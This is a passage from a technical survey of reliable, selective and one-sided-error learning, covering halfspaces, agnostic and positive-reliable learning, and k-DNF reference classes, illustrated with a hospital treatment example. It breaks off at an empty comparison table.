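Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, proved that a polynomial number of examples isn't enough even for monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "the treatment works if the patient has all of these features". Suppose there are 50 yes-or-no features and the treatment works only for patients with all 50. Every past patient had exactly 25 of them, so the treatment always failed. A new patient has a different set of 25. A rule that requires just her 25 features fits all the records, because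 each past patient lacked at least one of them, but it predicts success where the true rule predicts failure. The learner must therefore refuse every set of 25 it hasn't seen, out of about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ possible sets. An ordinary learner needs only about 3,800 examples to guarantee an error below 1% with 95% confidence.

Kivinen also proved that no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles, which are rules that set a range for each of two or more measurements. In his earlier thesis, *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (1992), he reported that the number of examples remains high even when inputs follow the uniform distribution. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), these results led most researchers to abandon the model by the early 1990s. El-Yaniv and Wiener revived it in 2010.

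### Coverage for halfspaces

A cut-off on one measurement is a halfspace in one dimension, where the method refused only 2% of patients. With two measurements, coverage can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, patients lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(". The treatment fails on the left arc and works on the right one. A new patient on the right arc may sit between two past successes, but because the arc bulges towards the failures, a straight line can separate her from both neighbours and put her with the failures. The same is true of every new patient, so the method refuses them all, no matter how many examples the hospital has. Yet any line between the arcs is a perfect classifier, and an ordinary learner would soon find a nearly perfect one.

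El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a better result when inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters. For a fixed $d$ and $\delta$, the refused share is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(\log m)^{d^2}}{m},$$

which approaches zero as $m$ grows. With ten measurements, however, the exponent is 100. Ignoring constants, the bound says nothing until $m$ exceeds about $10^{281}$. Actual coverage may be much better, since this is only an upper bound on refusals.

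Hopkins and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for at least one simple distribution, in which inputs are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. Up to logarithms and factors that depend only on $d$, the number of examples needed to refuse a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

Halving the refusals therefore takes about 45 times as many examples with ten measurements, and about 47 million times as many with 50. Letting the learner choose which inputs to label only reduces the exponent to about $(d-1)/2$. Even when every label is 1, the learner must refuse any new point that past examples don't surround, because a hyperplane can separate that point from them. This happens often in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

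For halfspaces, then, each agreement test is cheap to compute, but useful coverage may require an impossible number of examples.

### Comparing two patients

An expert can sometimes compare examples as well as label them. Hopkins and colleagues let the learner ask which of two past examples has the higher score under the true halfspace. Their later work with Mahajan, *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), gives the medical example "which patient looks healthier?" If the answer is A rather than B, the learner adds the linear inequality $\langle x_A - x_B, w\rangle \ge 0$ to the agreement test.

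Comparisons extend the accepted region beyond the past patients. If the treatment worked for both A and B, the labels alone determine the answer only for patients on the segment between them. If A also has a higher score than B, the score keeps rising along the line beyond A, so every patient on that part of the line also gets a 1.

With comparisons, the number of examples needed drops to about $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Halving the refusals takes slightly more than twice as many examples. The result requires that the distribution not place too many inputs very far out or very close to any single hyperplane. If the learner can choose its questions, it needs only about $d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ of them, up to smaller factors.

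A single wrong answer can still ruin the inference. The 2020 paper deals with experts whose chance of answering each question wrongly is below one half by at least a fixed amount. Asking again doesn't help, because the expert repeats the same answer. The algorithm first uses the comparisons to put examples in approximate order. It then builds from them a small set of examples whose labels and comparisons are very likely to be correct, applies the linear program to that set, and repeats.

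Hopkins and colleagues call the result "almost reliable". With high probability, the learner agrees with the best possible classifier on every input it accepts, though a patient's outcome may still differ from the prediction. They also prove that no finite number of labels is enough to achieve this for inputs spread evenly around a circle, even when every label is correct, because a line can always cut off a tiny arc of failures between two neighbouring successes.

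A hospital would need an expert whose comparisons between patients follow the same score that the true rule uses. A doctor who can tell which of two patients is healthier may not know which is more likely to benefit from the treatment.

### When no classifier is perfect

In most medical data, no classifier in the class fits every example, so the version space is empty. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) replaces it with the set of classifiers whose training error is close to the lowest in the class. The learner again answers only where all classifiers in the set agree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set is large enough to contain the best classifier in the class, in which case the learner's answers match that classifier's.

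This guarantees only that the learner agrees with the best classifier, so if the best classifier is wrong for 20% of the accepted patients, the learner is too. But fully reliable learning still requires almost no errors on accepted inputs.

The set includes every classifier whose training error is within

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(v\ln(2em/v)+\ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}}$$

of the lowest, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For halfspaces, $v = d+1$. With two measurements and 95% confidence, the margin is 94 percentage points for 1,000 patients, so practically every line stays in the set and the learner refuses almost everyone. The margin is about 12 points for 100,000 patients and 4 points for a million. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the refused share approaches zero as the sample grows, under further conditions on the noise and on how quickly the region of disagreement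 shrinks.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also give a test for a single patient. The learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, then the best one that gives the patient the opposite label. If the second classifier's training error rate is higher by more than the margin, the learner answers. They call this difference in error rates the disbelief index.

The test closely resembles the two feasibility checks but is far harder to compute. It requires an agnostic learning oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, and finding that classifier is computationally hard for halfspaces. The exact method in Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015) still relied on such an oracle.

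In their 2011 experiments, El-Yaniv and Wiener approximated the oracle with support vector machines, a standard way to train linear classifiers. To force the opposite label on a new patient, they added the patient to the training set with that label and ten times the combined weight of the training examples. They took the median disbelief index over 11 resampled training sets. They then compared the index with distance from the boundary on six medical datasets, using 100 training and 200 test cases and averaging over 500 repetitions. The index did better on five datasets and about equally well on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, selecting by distance did not bring error below 8% at any coverage, while error with the index fell to zero as refusals increased. These results support using the index to rank patients, but the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

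Huang and Juba point out that, even with an oracle, the method's conditional error may be far above the lowest possible. For example, if the best rule for all patients errs on 20% of them, but a different rule errs on only 1% of patients in some large region, the method follows the first rule and doesn't search for the second.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

All these coverage bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, its actions affect which examples it sees. Li, Littman and Walsh designed a framework for such cases in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order. For each one, the learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know" and then see the answer. The aim is to limit the total number of refusals rather than their probability.

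The unanimity rule also works here for a finite class with clean labels. The learner refuses only when the remaining classifiers disagree, and the correct label then eliminates at least one of them. With $N$ classifiers, the learner therefore refuses at most $N-1$ times and never errs.

An unfavourable order of patients can force the learner to refuse that often. Suppose the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 100 and the treatment works at or above it. If the true cut-off is 1 and patients arrive in the order 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 1, each outcome eliminates one candidate and the learner refuses 99 times. A learner that always guessed with the majority of the remaining candidates would make at most six errors, because each error eliminates at least half of them. If the cut-off can be any real number, the number of refusals has no limit, because each new patient may fall inside the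 remaining gap and narrow it only slightly.

In a longer version of the work, Li, Littman and colleagues (2011) catalogued classes that are learnable in this framework and used them for reinforcement learning from little experience. A refusal is useful there because it marks a situation that the system should explore.

Jessica Taylor and colleagues drew on this framework in a 2016 research agenda for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They proposed work on inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system detects that its training data don't determine how to classify a new case and asks a person. For example, if every patient who recovered was both young and treated at one clinic, the records don't show which of the two mattered, so an older patient at that clinic would be an ambiguous case.

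*Reliable prediction*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a similar plan for predicting how people would answer questions. The system predicts an answer when it expects to be reliable, and otherwise asks a human and adds the reply to its training data. If it looks for the most ambiguous questions, it may ask strange ones instead of informative ones, so the article suggests drawing questions only from a realistic model of those likely to arise.

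Choosing the class is difficult for both proposals. A small class may not contain the correct rule for what people want, so unanimous answers can be wrong. But if the class is flexible enough to fit the past data with either label on any new case, the members that fit the data will never all agree on a new case, and the system will have to ask about every one.

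## Reliable learning that avoids one kind of error

A hospital's rule can be wrong about many patients and still never recommend a useless treatment. In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009; journal version 2012) studied how to learn such rules in the agnostic setting, where there may be no classifier that fits all the data. One of their motivating problems was spam filtering, where losing a genuine email is far worse than letting spam through. They compare the learner only with classifiers that never make the worse error.

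### Positive, negative and full reliability

A classifier $c$ has two error rates:

$$\text{false}_+(c) = \Pr[c(x)=1 \text{ and } y=0], \qquad \text{false}_-(c) = \Pr[c(x)=0 \text{ and } y=1].$$

Both are shares of all patients, and together they add up to the ordinary error. Let $C^+$ be the set of classifiers in the class $C$ with no false positives. The benchmark is the lowest false negative rate among them:

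$$\text{opt}_+ = \min_{c \in C^+} \text{false}_-(c).$$

In positive-reliable learning, the learner must output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier $h$ with

$$\text{false}_+(h) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{false}_-(h) \le \text{opt}_+ + \varepsilon.$$

Negative-reliable learning swaps the two kinds of error. Fully reliable learning lets the classifier abstain, but limits both kinds of error.

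Suppose a laboratory value is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The treatment always fails below 40, always works above 70, and works for half the patients in between. The hospital predicts success for values above some cut-off.

| Cut-off | False positives | False negatives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 55 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 70 | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Ordinary agnostic learning ranks these equally. A positive-reliable learner has to do nearly as well as the cut-off at 70, and a negative-reliable learner nearly as well as the cut-off at 40.

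The benchmark is the best classifier with no false positives, and it can be much worse than the best classifier with very few. Suppose the treatment also fails for one in a thousand patients above 70, spread evenly over that range. Every cut-off below 100 now produces some false positives, so the only classifier in $C^+$ is the one that always predicts 0. That classifier misses all the patients the treatment would help, about 45% of the total. A learner that never recommends the treatment therefore satisfies the definition, even though a cut-off at 70 would be wrong for only 0.1% of the patients it selects.

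In *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis (2024) state that if no halfspace avoids false positives, the learner may predict the negative label everywhere. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assume that the class contains the two constant classifiers, so that a benchmark always exists. Such a benchmark may still be useless, and the guarantee is valuable only if some sizeable region of inputs contains no failures.

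Kalai and colleagues also define a tolerant version that lets the user set limits on the rates of false positives and false negatives. The learner is then measured against the best classifier within those limits. In the example, permitting false positives for 0.03% of all patients would make the cut-off at 70 a valid benchmark again.

### Combining two classifiers into one that abstains

A positive-reliable classifier can be trusted when it predicts 1, and a negative-reliable one when it predicts 0. To get a classifier reliable in both directions, the hospital trains one of each, predicts where they agree, and abstains elsewhere. With cut-offs at 70 and 40, the combined classifier predicts success above 70 and failure below 40, and abstains on everyone in between. Coverage is 70% and there are no errors.

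With halfspaces, the best such pair usually has parallel boundaries. If the boundaries crossed, the positive-reliable classifier would predict 1 and the negative-reliable one would predict 0 in some region. Both predictions have to be correct, so no patient can be in that region. Kalai and colleagues call the parallel version a halfspace sandwich, with one slice labelled 1, another labelled 0 and a refused layer between them.

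Real learners find only approximately reliable classifiers, so Kalai and colleagues run each learner with $\varepsilon/4$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The combined classifier wrongly predicts 1 only if the first classifier has a false positive, and wrongly predicts 0 only if the second has a false negative, so its joint error is at most $\varepsilon/2$.

Coverage follows because one of the two classifiers is wrong whenever they disagree. The share of patients who don't get a correct prediction is therefore at most the sum of the two classifiers' total errors. Each total is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its benchmark, and the two benchmarks add up to the share that the best errorless pair refuses (15% + 15% = 30% in the example). So the share of patients the combined classifier gets right is at most $\varepsilon$ below that pair's share.

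With $\varepsilon$ = 4%, for example, the learners might return cut-offs at 68 and 42. The hospital would then make no prediction for 26% of patients and a wrong prediction for 2%, one point from each end of the uncertain range. The error rate among patients who receive a prediction would be 2.7%.

Permitting a few errors greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The unanimity rule can require exponentially many, but Kalai and Kanade note that reliable learning, like ordinary and agnostic learning, needs only a number polynomial in the VC dimension. The main obstacle for halfspaces is therefore computing time.

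### Using an agnostic learner

Kalai and colleagues show how to turn any efficient agnostic learner into an efficient reliable one. An agnostic learner treats both kinds of error equally, so their method changes some training labels to make false positives count more.

Labels of 0 stay as they are. Each label of 1 stays with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/4$ and otherwise becomes 0. Consider a patient whom the treatment helped. A classifier that predicts 1 for her now disagrees with her label with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon/4$, and one that predicts 0 disagrees with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/4$. Missing her therefore adds only $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected error. For a patient whom the treatment didn't help, predicting 1 still adds a full error. If $p_1$ is the original share of successes, the error of a classifier $g$ on the new labels is

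$$\text{false}_+(g) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\text{false}_-(g) + \left(\frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)p_1.$$

The last term is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The next step is to run the agnostic learner on the new labels with accuracy $\varepsilon^2/2$. Its output $h$ must do nearly as well as the best classifier with no false positives, which gives

$$\text{false}_+(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\text{false}_-(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\text{opt}_+ + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

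Dropping the first term and dividing by $\varepsilon/2$ gives $\text{false}_-(h) \le \text{opt}_+ + \varepsilon$. Dropping the second term instead gives $\text{false}_+(h) \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon^2/2$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. These are the two conditions for positive-reliable learning.

In the laboratory example with $\varepsilon$ = 10%, a missed success counts one twentieth as much as a false positive. The agnostic learner must be accurate to 0.5%, which limits it to cut-offs between about 69 and 80. The range extends much further above 70 than below it because false positives count so much more.

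The method leaves the inputs unchanged, so it can turn an agnostic learner that works only for Gaussian inputs into a reliable learner for the same inputs. But the agnostic learner must be far more accurate. For $\varepsilon$ = 1%, it must be accurate to within 0.005%. If the number of examples it needs grows with the inverse square of this margin, it needs 40,000 times as many as it would for 1%. For practical use, Kalai and Kanade suggest simpler approaches, such as giving negative examples more weight or predicting 1 only where an ordinary classifier is most confident.

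### Between ordinary and agnostic learning

Reliable learning is also at least as hard as learning from clean labels. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, $\text{opt}_+$ is zero, so a positive-reliable learner must keep both error rates below $\varepsilon$. Reliable learning therefore lies between learning from clean labels and agnostic learning in difficulty.

Parity rules suggest that reliable learning can be easier than agnostic learning. A parity rule counts how many features from some chosen set a patient has, and predicts 1 if the number is odd. Several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of learning such rules from noisy labels. Yet Kalai and Kanade show that parity rules can be learned reliably. This follows from an equivalence between reliable learning and a form of learning for changed input distributions.

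The method that follows from their proofs uses only the failures. It combines two records by marking a feature as present if exactly one of the two patients had it, so 110 and 011 give 101. If a parity rule predicts 0 for both records, it also predicts 0 for the combination. The learner predicts 0 for every record it can build from past failures this way, and 1 for all others. Any parity rule with no false positives also predicts 0 for every record in this set, so the learner misses no more successes than the best such rule. A new failure outside the set is a false positive, but adding it to the training data enlarges the set. With 50 features this can happen at most 50 times, so such failures soon become rare.

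Conjunctions suggest a gap on the other side, since they are easy to learn from clean labels but probably hard to learn reliably.

### One-sided polynomial approximation

Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, found a more general reason why avoiding one kind of error can be easier. They use $n$ yes-or-no features and write features and labels as $+1$ or $-1$. The learner looks for a polynomial $p(x)$ in the features that imitates a classifier $c$. A polynomial of degree $d$ can have about $n^d$ coefficients, so running time depends mainly on how low the degree can be. The necessary degree depends in turn on how closely $p$ must follow $c$:

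| Learning problem | $p(x)$ where $c(x)=-1$ | $p(x)$ where $c(x)=+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | below 0 | above 0 |
| Positive-reliable | within $\varepsilon$ of $-1$ | at least $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Agnostic | within $\varepsilon$ of $-1$ | within $\varepsilon$ of $+1$ |

The positive-reliable condition is called a one-sided approximation because it sets no upper limit on $p(x)$ where $c$ predicts success. Suppose $p(x)=50$ for a patient in this region. The standard agnostic method penalizes the distance between $p(x)$ and the label, so if the treatment failed for her, the penalty would be 51. A few such errors could give a good polynomial a large total penalty. This can't happen in positive-reliable learning because the benchmark has no false positives, so the treatment must have worked for her.

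The learner finds its polynomial by solving

$$\min_p \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \max\{0,\,1-p(x_i)\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x_i) \le -1+\varepsilon \ \text{ whenever } y_i=-1.$$

It also limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which limits the number of examples needed. The resulting problem is a linear program. Very high values on successes carry no penalty, and each success that the benchmark misses adds about 2 to the total penalty. For a new patient, the learner predicts success if $p(x)$ is at least 1 and failure if it is at most $-1$. In between, it predicts success with probability $(1+p(x))/2$. It therefore predicts success for a training failure with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$.

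The main application is to majority rules, which predict success if a patient has more than half of some chosen set of features. Majorities are halfspaces in which every chosen feature has equal weight. Kanade and Thaler learn them with full reliability, for any input distribution, in time

$$2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})}$$

for a fixed $\varepsilon$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. No known agnostic algorithm for this problem takes less than exponential time in $n$.

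The square root comes from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between $-1$ and $1$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and then rise steeply. With $n$ features, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree about $\sqrt n$ can stay in that range for every losing vote and be at least 2 when the vote is won by one or more. Raising it to the fourth power, dividing by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a one-sided approximation with $\varepsilon = 1/4$, since the values are then between $-1$ and $-0.75$ for losing votes and at least 3 for winning ones.

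The running time grows more slowly, but the algorithm is still impractical at moderate sizes. With 100 features, this construction has degree 40, and the linear program has up to about $4\times10^{28}$ coefficients. Kanade and Thaler call the result the first evidence that fully reliable learning may be strictly easier than agnostic learning. The result doesn't prove this, because someone may still find a faster agnostic algorithm.

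Halfspaces with unequal weights can be harder. If the weights are whole numbers with absolute values that add up to $W$, the degree grows roughly as $\sqrt W$. This helps as long as $W$ grows more slowly than $n^2$, but some halfspaces need much larger weights. Kanade and Thaler show that for at least one halfspace, every one-sided approximation has degree proportional to $n$. That is little improvement, since a polynomial of degree $n$ can represent any rule on $n$ yes-or-no features.

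The proof starts from a halfspace that Alexander Sherstov had studied. If this halfspace had a low-degree one-sided approximation, adding two copies of the approximation, each applied to a separate set of features, would give a low-degree polynomial with the right sign for the rule "both halfspaces predict success". Sherstov had proved that no such polynomial exists. This rules out the polynomial method for arbitrary halfspaces, but other methods might still work, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use a different one for Gaussian inputs.

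### Small regions

All these guarantees limit joint error, so they guarantee little about accuracy within small groups. Suppose the treatment always works for the 1% of patients with a rare mutation, and every other group has some failures. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the learner may ignore the mutation and select a different 1% of patients, for whom the treatment works half the time. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, and it misses only half a percentage point more successes than the benchmark. Both figures are within the limits, yet the treatment works for only half the patients who are told it will. Even a classifier that is wrong about every patient it selects would meet the limits, with 1% false positives and one percentage point more missed successes.

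To limit conditional error, the learner has to make $\varepsilon$ small compared with the region's coverage. Durgin and Juba (2018), in *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs*, work out how small. Suppose some classifier in the class has no false positives and predicts 1 for at least a share $\mu$ of patients. To get a conditional error of at most $\varepsilon$, they run the positive-reliable learner with

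$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon\mu}{2}.$$

The learner then finds at most $\varepsilon\mu/2$ fewer successes than the benchmark, so it predicts 1 for at least a share $(1-\varepsilon/2)\mu$ of patients. At most $\varepsilon\mu/2$ of all patients are false positives. The conditional error is therefore at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\mu/2}{(1-\varepsilon/2)\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon/2}{1-\varepsilon/2} \le \varepsilon.$$

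For the mutation group and a conditional error of 2%, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.01%. Out of 10,000 patients, the learner selects at least 99, of whom at most one is a false positive.

The conversion takes polynomial time in $1/\mu$, but it can still require a lot of data and computation. The hospital must see about 100 patients on average to find one with the mutation. If the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon'^2$, a region with 1% coverage needs 2,500 times as many examples as one with 50% coverage. If the reliable learner is built from an agnostic one, the agnostic learner must be accurate to $\varepsilon'^2/2$, or five parts in a billion.

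### Heuristics and abduction

Researchers had studied similar problems under other names. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) considered applications in which one kind of error would be catastrophic. They also studied heuristics, rules that account for only some of the positive examples. For example, a hospital may have no simple rule that identifies everyone who benefits from a treatment, but still have a safe one that identifies a third of them. The goal of heuristic learning is to find a rule with almost no false positives that identifies as many positives as the best such rule in the class.

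Brendan Juba's 2016 model, learning to abduce, starts from an observation and looks for a condition that would explain it. A typical use is to find which faults in a circuit would account for a wrong output. The learner receives examples, an observation and a list of attributes that the explanation may use. It looks for a condition $h$ that holds as often as possible and almost guarantees the observation:

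$$\Pr[\text{observation} \mid h(x)=1] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

In a hospital, the observation could be that the treatment worked, and the permitted attributes would be facts known before treatment. An explanation would then describe patients who almost always benefit.

Durgin and Juba prove that heuristic learning and positive-reliable learning are computationally equivalent when an errorless rule exists. Heuristic learning measures the positives a rule finds, while positive-reliable learning measures those it misses. If 45% of all patients benefit, a rule that finds 30% of all patients to be positive, without error, misses the remaining 15%.

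Abduction differs more because it limits conditional error. A positive-reliable learner run with $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\mu/2$ solves abduction. To use an abductive learner for positive-reliable learning, Durgin and Juba use binary search to find the largest $\mu$ for which it succeeds, and predict 1 wherever the resulting explanation holds. The explanation's joint error is no larger than its conditional error, so false positives stay within the limit. If the largest $\mu$ is below $\varepsilon$, they always predict 0, which misses at most $\varepsilon$ more successes than the benchmark. Always predicting 0 is valid in positive-reliable learning but not in abduction, where the explanation must hold for some inputs.

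This equivalence requires an abductive learner that finds nearly the largest errorless region. Juba's original definition allows a much smaller region, as long as its coverage shrinks only polynomially. Durgin and Juba show that even this weaker goal probably can't be achieved efficiently for conjunctions.

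## Reference classes defined by logical rules

Doctors often describe a group of patients by a list of conditions, such as "over 70, non-smoker, no diabetes". For some such rules, a simple algorithm finds a reference class with almost no errors, whatever the distribution of patients. But for others, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, and that difficulty carries over to halfspaces.

### Conjunctions, DNFs and k-DNFs

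Suppose each patient has $n$ yes-or-no features. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as "smoker" or "non-smoker". A conjunction, or term, joins literals with "and", as in "has the mutation and doesn't smoke", and holds for a patient only if every literal does. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula joins terms with "or", as in "(has the mutation and doesn't smoke) or (is over 70 and has high blood pressure and has no diabetes)". A $k$-DNF can have any number of terms, but each has at most $k$ literals, so this example is a 3-DNF.

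The limit on length keeps the number of possible terms manageable. With 50 features, there are 5,000 terms of one or two literals but about $7\times10^{23}$ terms of any length, because a term can require, exclude or ignore each feature.

In this section, a rule acts as a selector. The hospital predicts success for every patient who satisfies the rule and abstains on everyone else.

### The elimination algorithm

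*Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples* (Juba, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds such rules. The algorithm starts with every term of at most $k$ literals and removes each one that holds for a patient whose treatment failed. The remaining terms, joined with "or", form the rule. John Stuart Mill proposed essentially this method in 1843, and Leslie Valiant analysed it in 1984 as a way to learn disjunctions.

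Here are six past patients:

| Patient | Mutation | Smoker | Over 70 | Treatment worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | no | no | no | no |
| F | no | yes | yes | no |

With $k = 2$ there are 18 terms, six single literals and twelve pairs. Patient D satisfies six of them: "mutation", "smoker", "70 or under" and the three pairs of these. The algorithm strikes out all six. Patient E eliminates five more and patient F another four, which leaves three:

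- mutation and non-smoker
- mutation and over 70
- non-smoker and over 70

The rule accepts A and B. It refuses C, although the treatment worked for her, because every short term that holds for her also holds for at least one patient for whom the treatment failed. No past patient satisfies the third term, so it remains only because no failed case has ruled it out.

The rule covers at least as many patients as any errorless k-DNF. Let $h^*$ be a k-DNF that never holds for a patient whose treatment fails. None of its terms holds for such a patient, so the algorithm never removes any of them. The final rule $h$ therefore contains every term of $h^*$, so it accepts every patient whom $h^*$ accepts. This argument holds for any distribution of patients.

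The rule can still make errors, because a bad term may survive by luck. Suppose $h^*$ has coverage $\mu$ and the hospital wants a conditional error of at most $\varepsilon$. A k-DNF with coverage at least $\mu$ and a higher conditional error has a joint error above $\mu\varepsilon$. As with error-free held-out cases, the chance that $m$ past patients include none of its errors is at most $e^{-\mu\varepsilon m}$. With $N$ possible terms there are at most $2^N$ k-DNFs, so the chance that any bad one looks errorless is at most $\delta$ when

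$$m \ge \frac{N\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\mu\varepsilon}.$$

With 5,000 terms, 20% coverage, 5% conditional error and 95% confidence, the required sample is about 347,000 patients. The computation is easier than collecting the data, since it takes at most 1.7 billion simple checks. For a fixed $k$, both the amount of data and the computing time grow polynomially with the number of features.

Unlike the unanimity rule, elimination accepts a patient if even one k-DNF with no recorded errors accepts her. It doesn't guarantee zero errors, but it avoids the collapse in coverage.

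### Rules that must include the query point

A hospital that wants a prediction for one particular patient needs a rule that accepts her. Juba shows that elimination already finds such a rule whenever some errorless k-DNF accepts her, because the final rule contains every errorless k-DNF. If no remaining term holds for her, no errorless k-DNF accepts her and the hospital abstains.

A new patient who is over 70, doesn't smoke and lacks the mutation satisfies only the untested third term, so the hospital would predict success for her without a single comparable case. Juba also describes a cautious version that removes terms no past patient satisfies. To ensure that this reduces coverage only slightly, his bound requires about 6 million patients in the example above, instead of 347,000.

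The hospital can also run the search twice, once for a class in which the treatment works and once for a class in which it fails. Two classes with almost no errors can disagree about a patient, though two with none can't if records like hers ever occur. Juba's example is Tweety, a penguin. The class of birds supports the prediction that Tweety flies, and the class of penguins supports the opposite. Juba suggests searching within each class for a smaller class that supports the opposite prediction. The search among birds finds penguins, which don't fly, but the search among penguins finds no class that flies, so the prediction that Tweety doesn't fly seems better.

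This agrees with Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes. But k-DNFs can join different groups with "or", and the philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, who developed Reichenbach's approach, excluded such reference classes.

### Tolerating exceptions

A single flightless bird eliminates "bird" as a reason to predict flight. Medical data contain many exceptions to such rules, so Juba also gives a tolerant version of the algorithm. Suppose the best k-DNF has coverage $\mu$ and conditional error $\varepsilon$. Its joint error is then $\mu\varepsilon$, and none of its terms can have a higher one. The tolerant version removes a term only when its joint error on the sample exceeds $8\mu\varepsilon$, which allows for sampling error and a rough estimate of $\mu$.

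However, thousands of other terms may pass the same test, each with its own errors. Together they can raise the conditional error to about $n^k\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. In Juba's example with 100 possible terms, the method may return an explanation that fails 10% of the time even when there is one that fails 0.1% of the time.

Zhang, Mathew and Juba, in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning to Perform Exception-Tolerant Abduction*, reduced the factor to roughly $\sqrt{n^k}$ by choosing terms jointly. They treat the task as a covering problem in which each term covers the patients who satisfy it. The goal is to cover a share $\mu$ of all patients with the lowest proportion of failures. Their algorithm works as follows:

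1. Discard every term that covers more than $X$ failures.
2. Ignore failures that many of the remaining terms cover, since the final rule will probably include them anyway.
3. Repeatedly add the term with the fewest remaining failures per newly covered patient, until the rule covers enough patients.
4. Count all the failures again, repeat for every value of $X$, and keep the best rule.

Readers usually want a short rule, and *Learning Abduction under Partial Observability* (Juba, Li and Miller, 2018) gives a much better guarantee for that case. Suppose the best rule has $r$ terms. The method discards terms with too many failures, then greedily adds the term that covers the most new patients. It needs at most about $r\ln(\mu m)$ terms to cover $\mu m$ patients, and each term has a joint error of about $\mu\varepsilon$ or less. The conditional error is therefore at most about $r\ln(\mu m)\,\varepsilon$.

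The difference is large for a hospital with 5,000 possible terms and 10,000 patients to cover, if the best rule has three terms and errs on 0.1% of the patients it accepts:

| Method | Approximate factor, with constants | Guaranteed conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant elimination | 320,000 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 900 | 90% |
| Juba and colleagues | 30 | 3% |

These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors can be much lower. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial data with 100 features. When the labels came from a hidden k-DNF with 5% flipped at random, both their algorithm and tolerant elimination had errors of about 6%. When the labels came from a random halfspace, tolerant elimination was wrong about half the time, no better than accepting everyone. Their algorithm had much lower error, particularly at low coverage. However, a simple baseline that added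 terms in order of error rate did almost as well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

### Exceptions and a query point together

A method that tolerates errors may find a rule that leaves out the patient who needs a prediction. *More Accurate Learning of k-DNF Reference Classes* (Juba and Li, 2020) adapts both covering methods to include her. For short rules, the adapted method adds one more acceptable term that holds for her, which barely changes the guarantee.

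The method for longer rules needs a larger change because it minimizes the proportion of failures. Suppose the only term that holds for the patient covers 50 people, 20 of whom had failures. If the hospital needs a class of 200 and adds 150 people without failures, the class has a 10% failure rate. Adding another 800 people, 10 of whom had failures, lowers the rate to 3%. An algorithm that stops at the required coverage can therefore end far from the lowest proportion. Juba and Li's algorithm starts from each term that holds for the patient in turn, greedily adds other terms, and continues past the required coverage as long as the proportion of failures falls. It keeps the best result, and its guarantee is still a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n^k}$.

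This dilution doesn't help the patient, because the 3% rate is for all 1,000 people, while the treatment failed for 40% of those who share her term. Kyburg and Pollock's ban on classes joined with "or" would exclude such a mixture. The method for short rules has a similar weakness. If the best rule has 20% coverage and 1% error, a term that holds for up to 0.2% of patients passes the test even if the treatment failed for every patient it covers.

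Juba and Li tested the longer-rule method on a dataset of loans with 36 yes-or-no features. They trained three classifiers on the loans and looked for a 3-DNF to explain each classifier's decision about a given loan. They compared the results with those of two established explanation methods by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin: LIME, which fits a simple model around the query point, and Anchors, which searches for a conjunction. In the table, conditional error is the share of covered loans on which the classifier made a different decision than it did on the given loan.

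| Classifier explained | Anchors: error and coverage | LIME: error and coverage | 3-DNF: error and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
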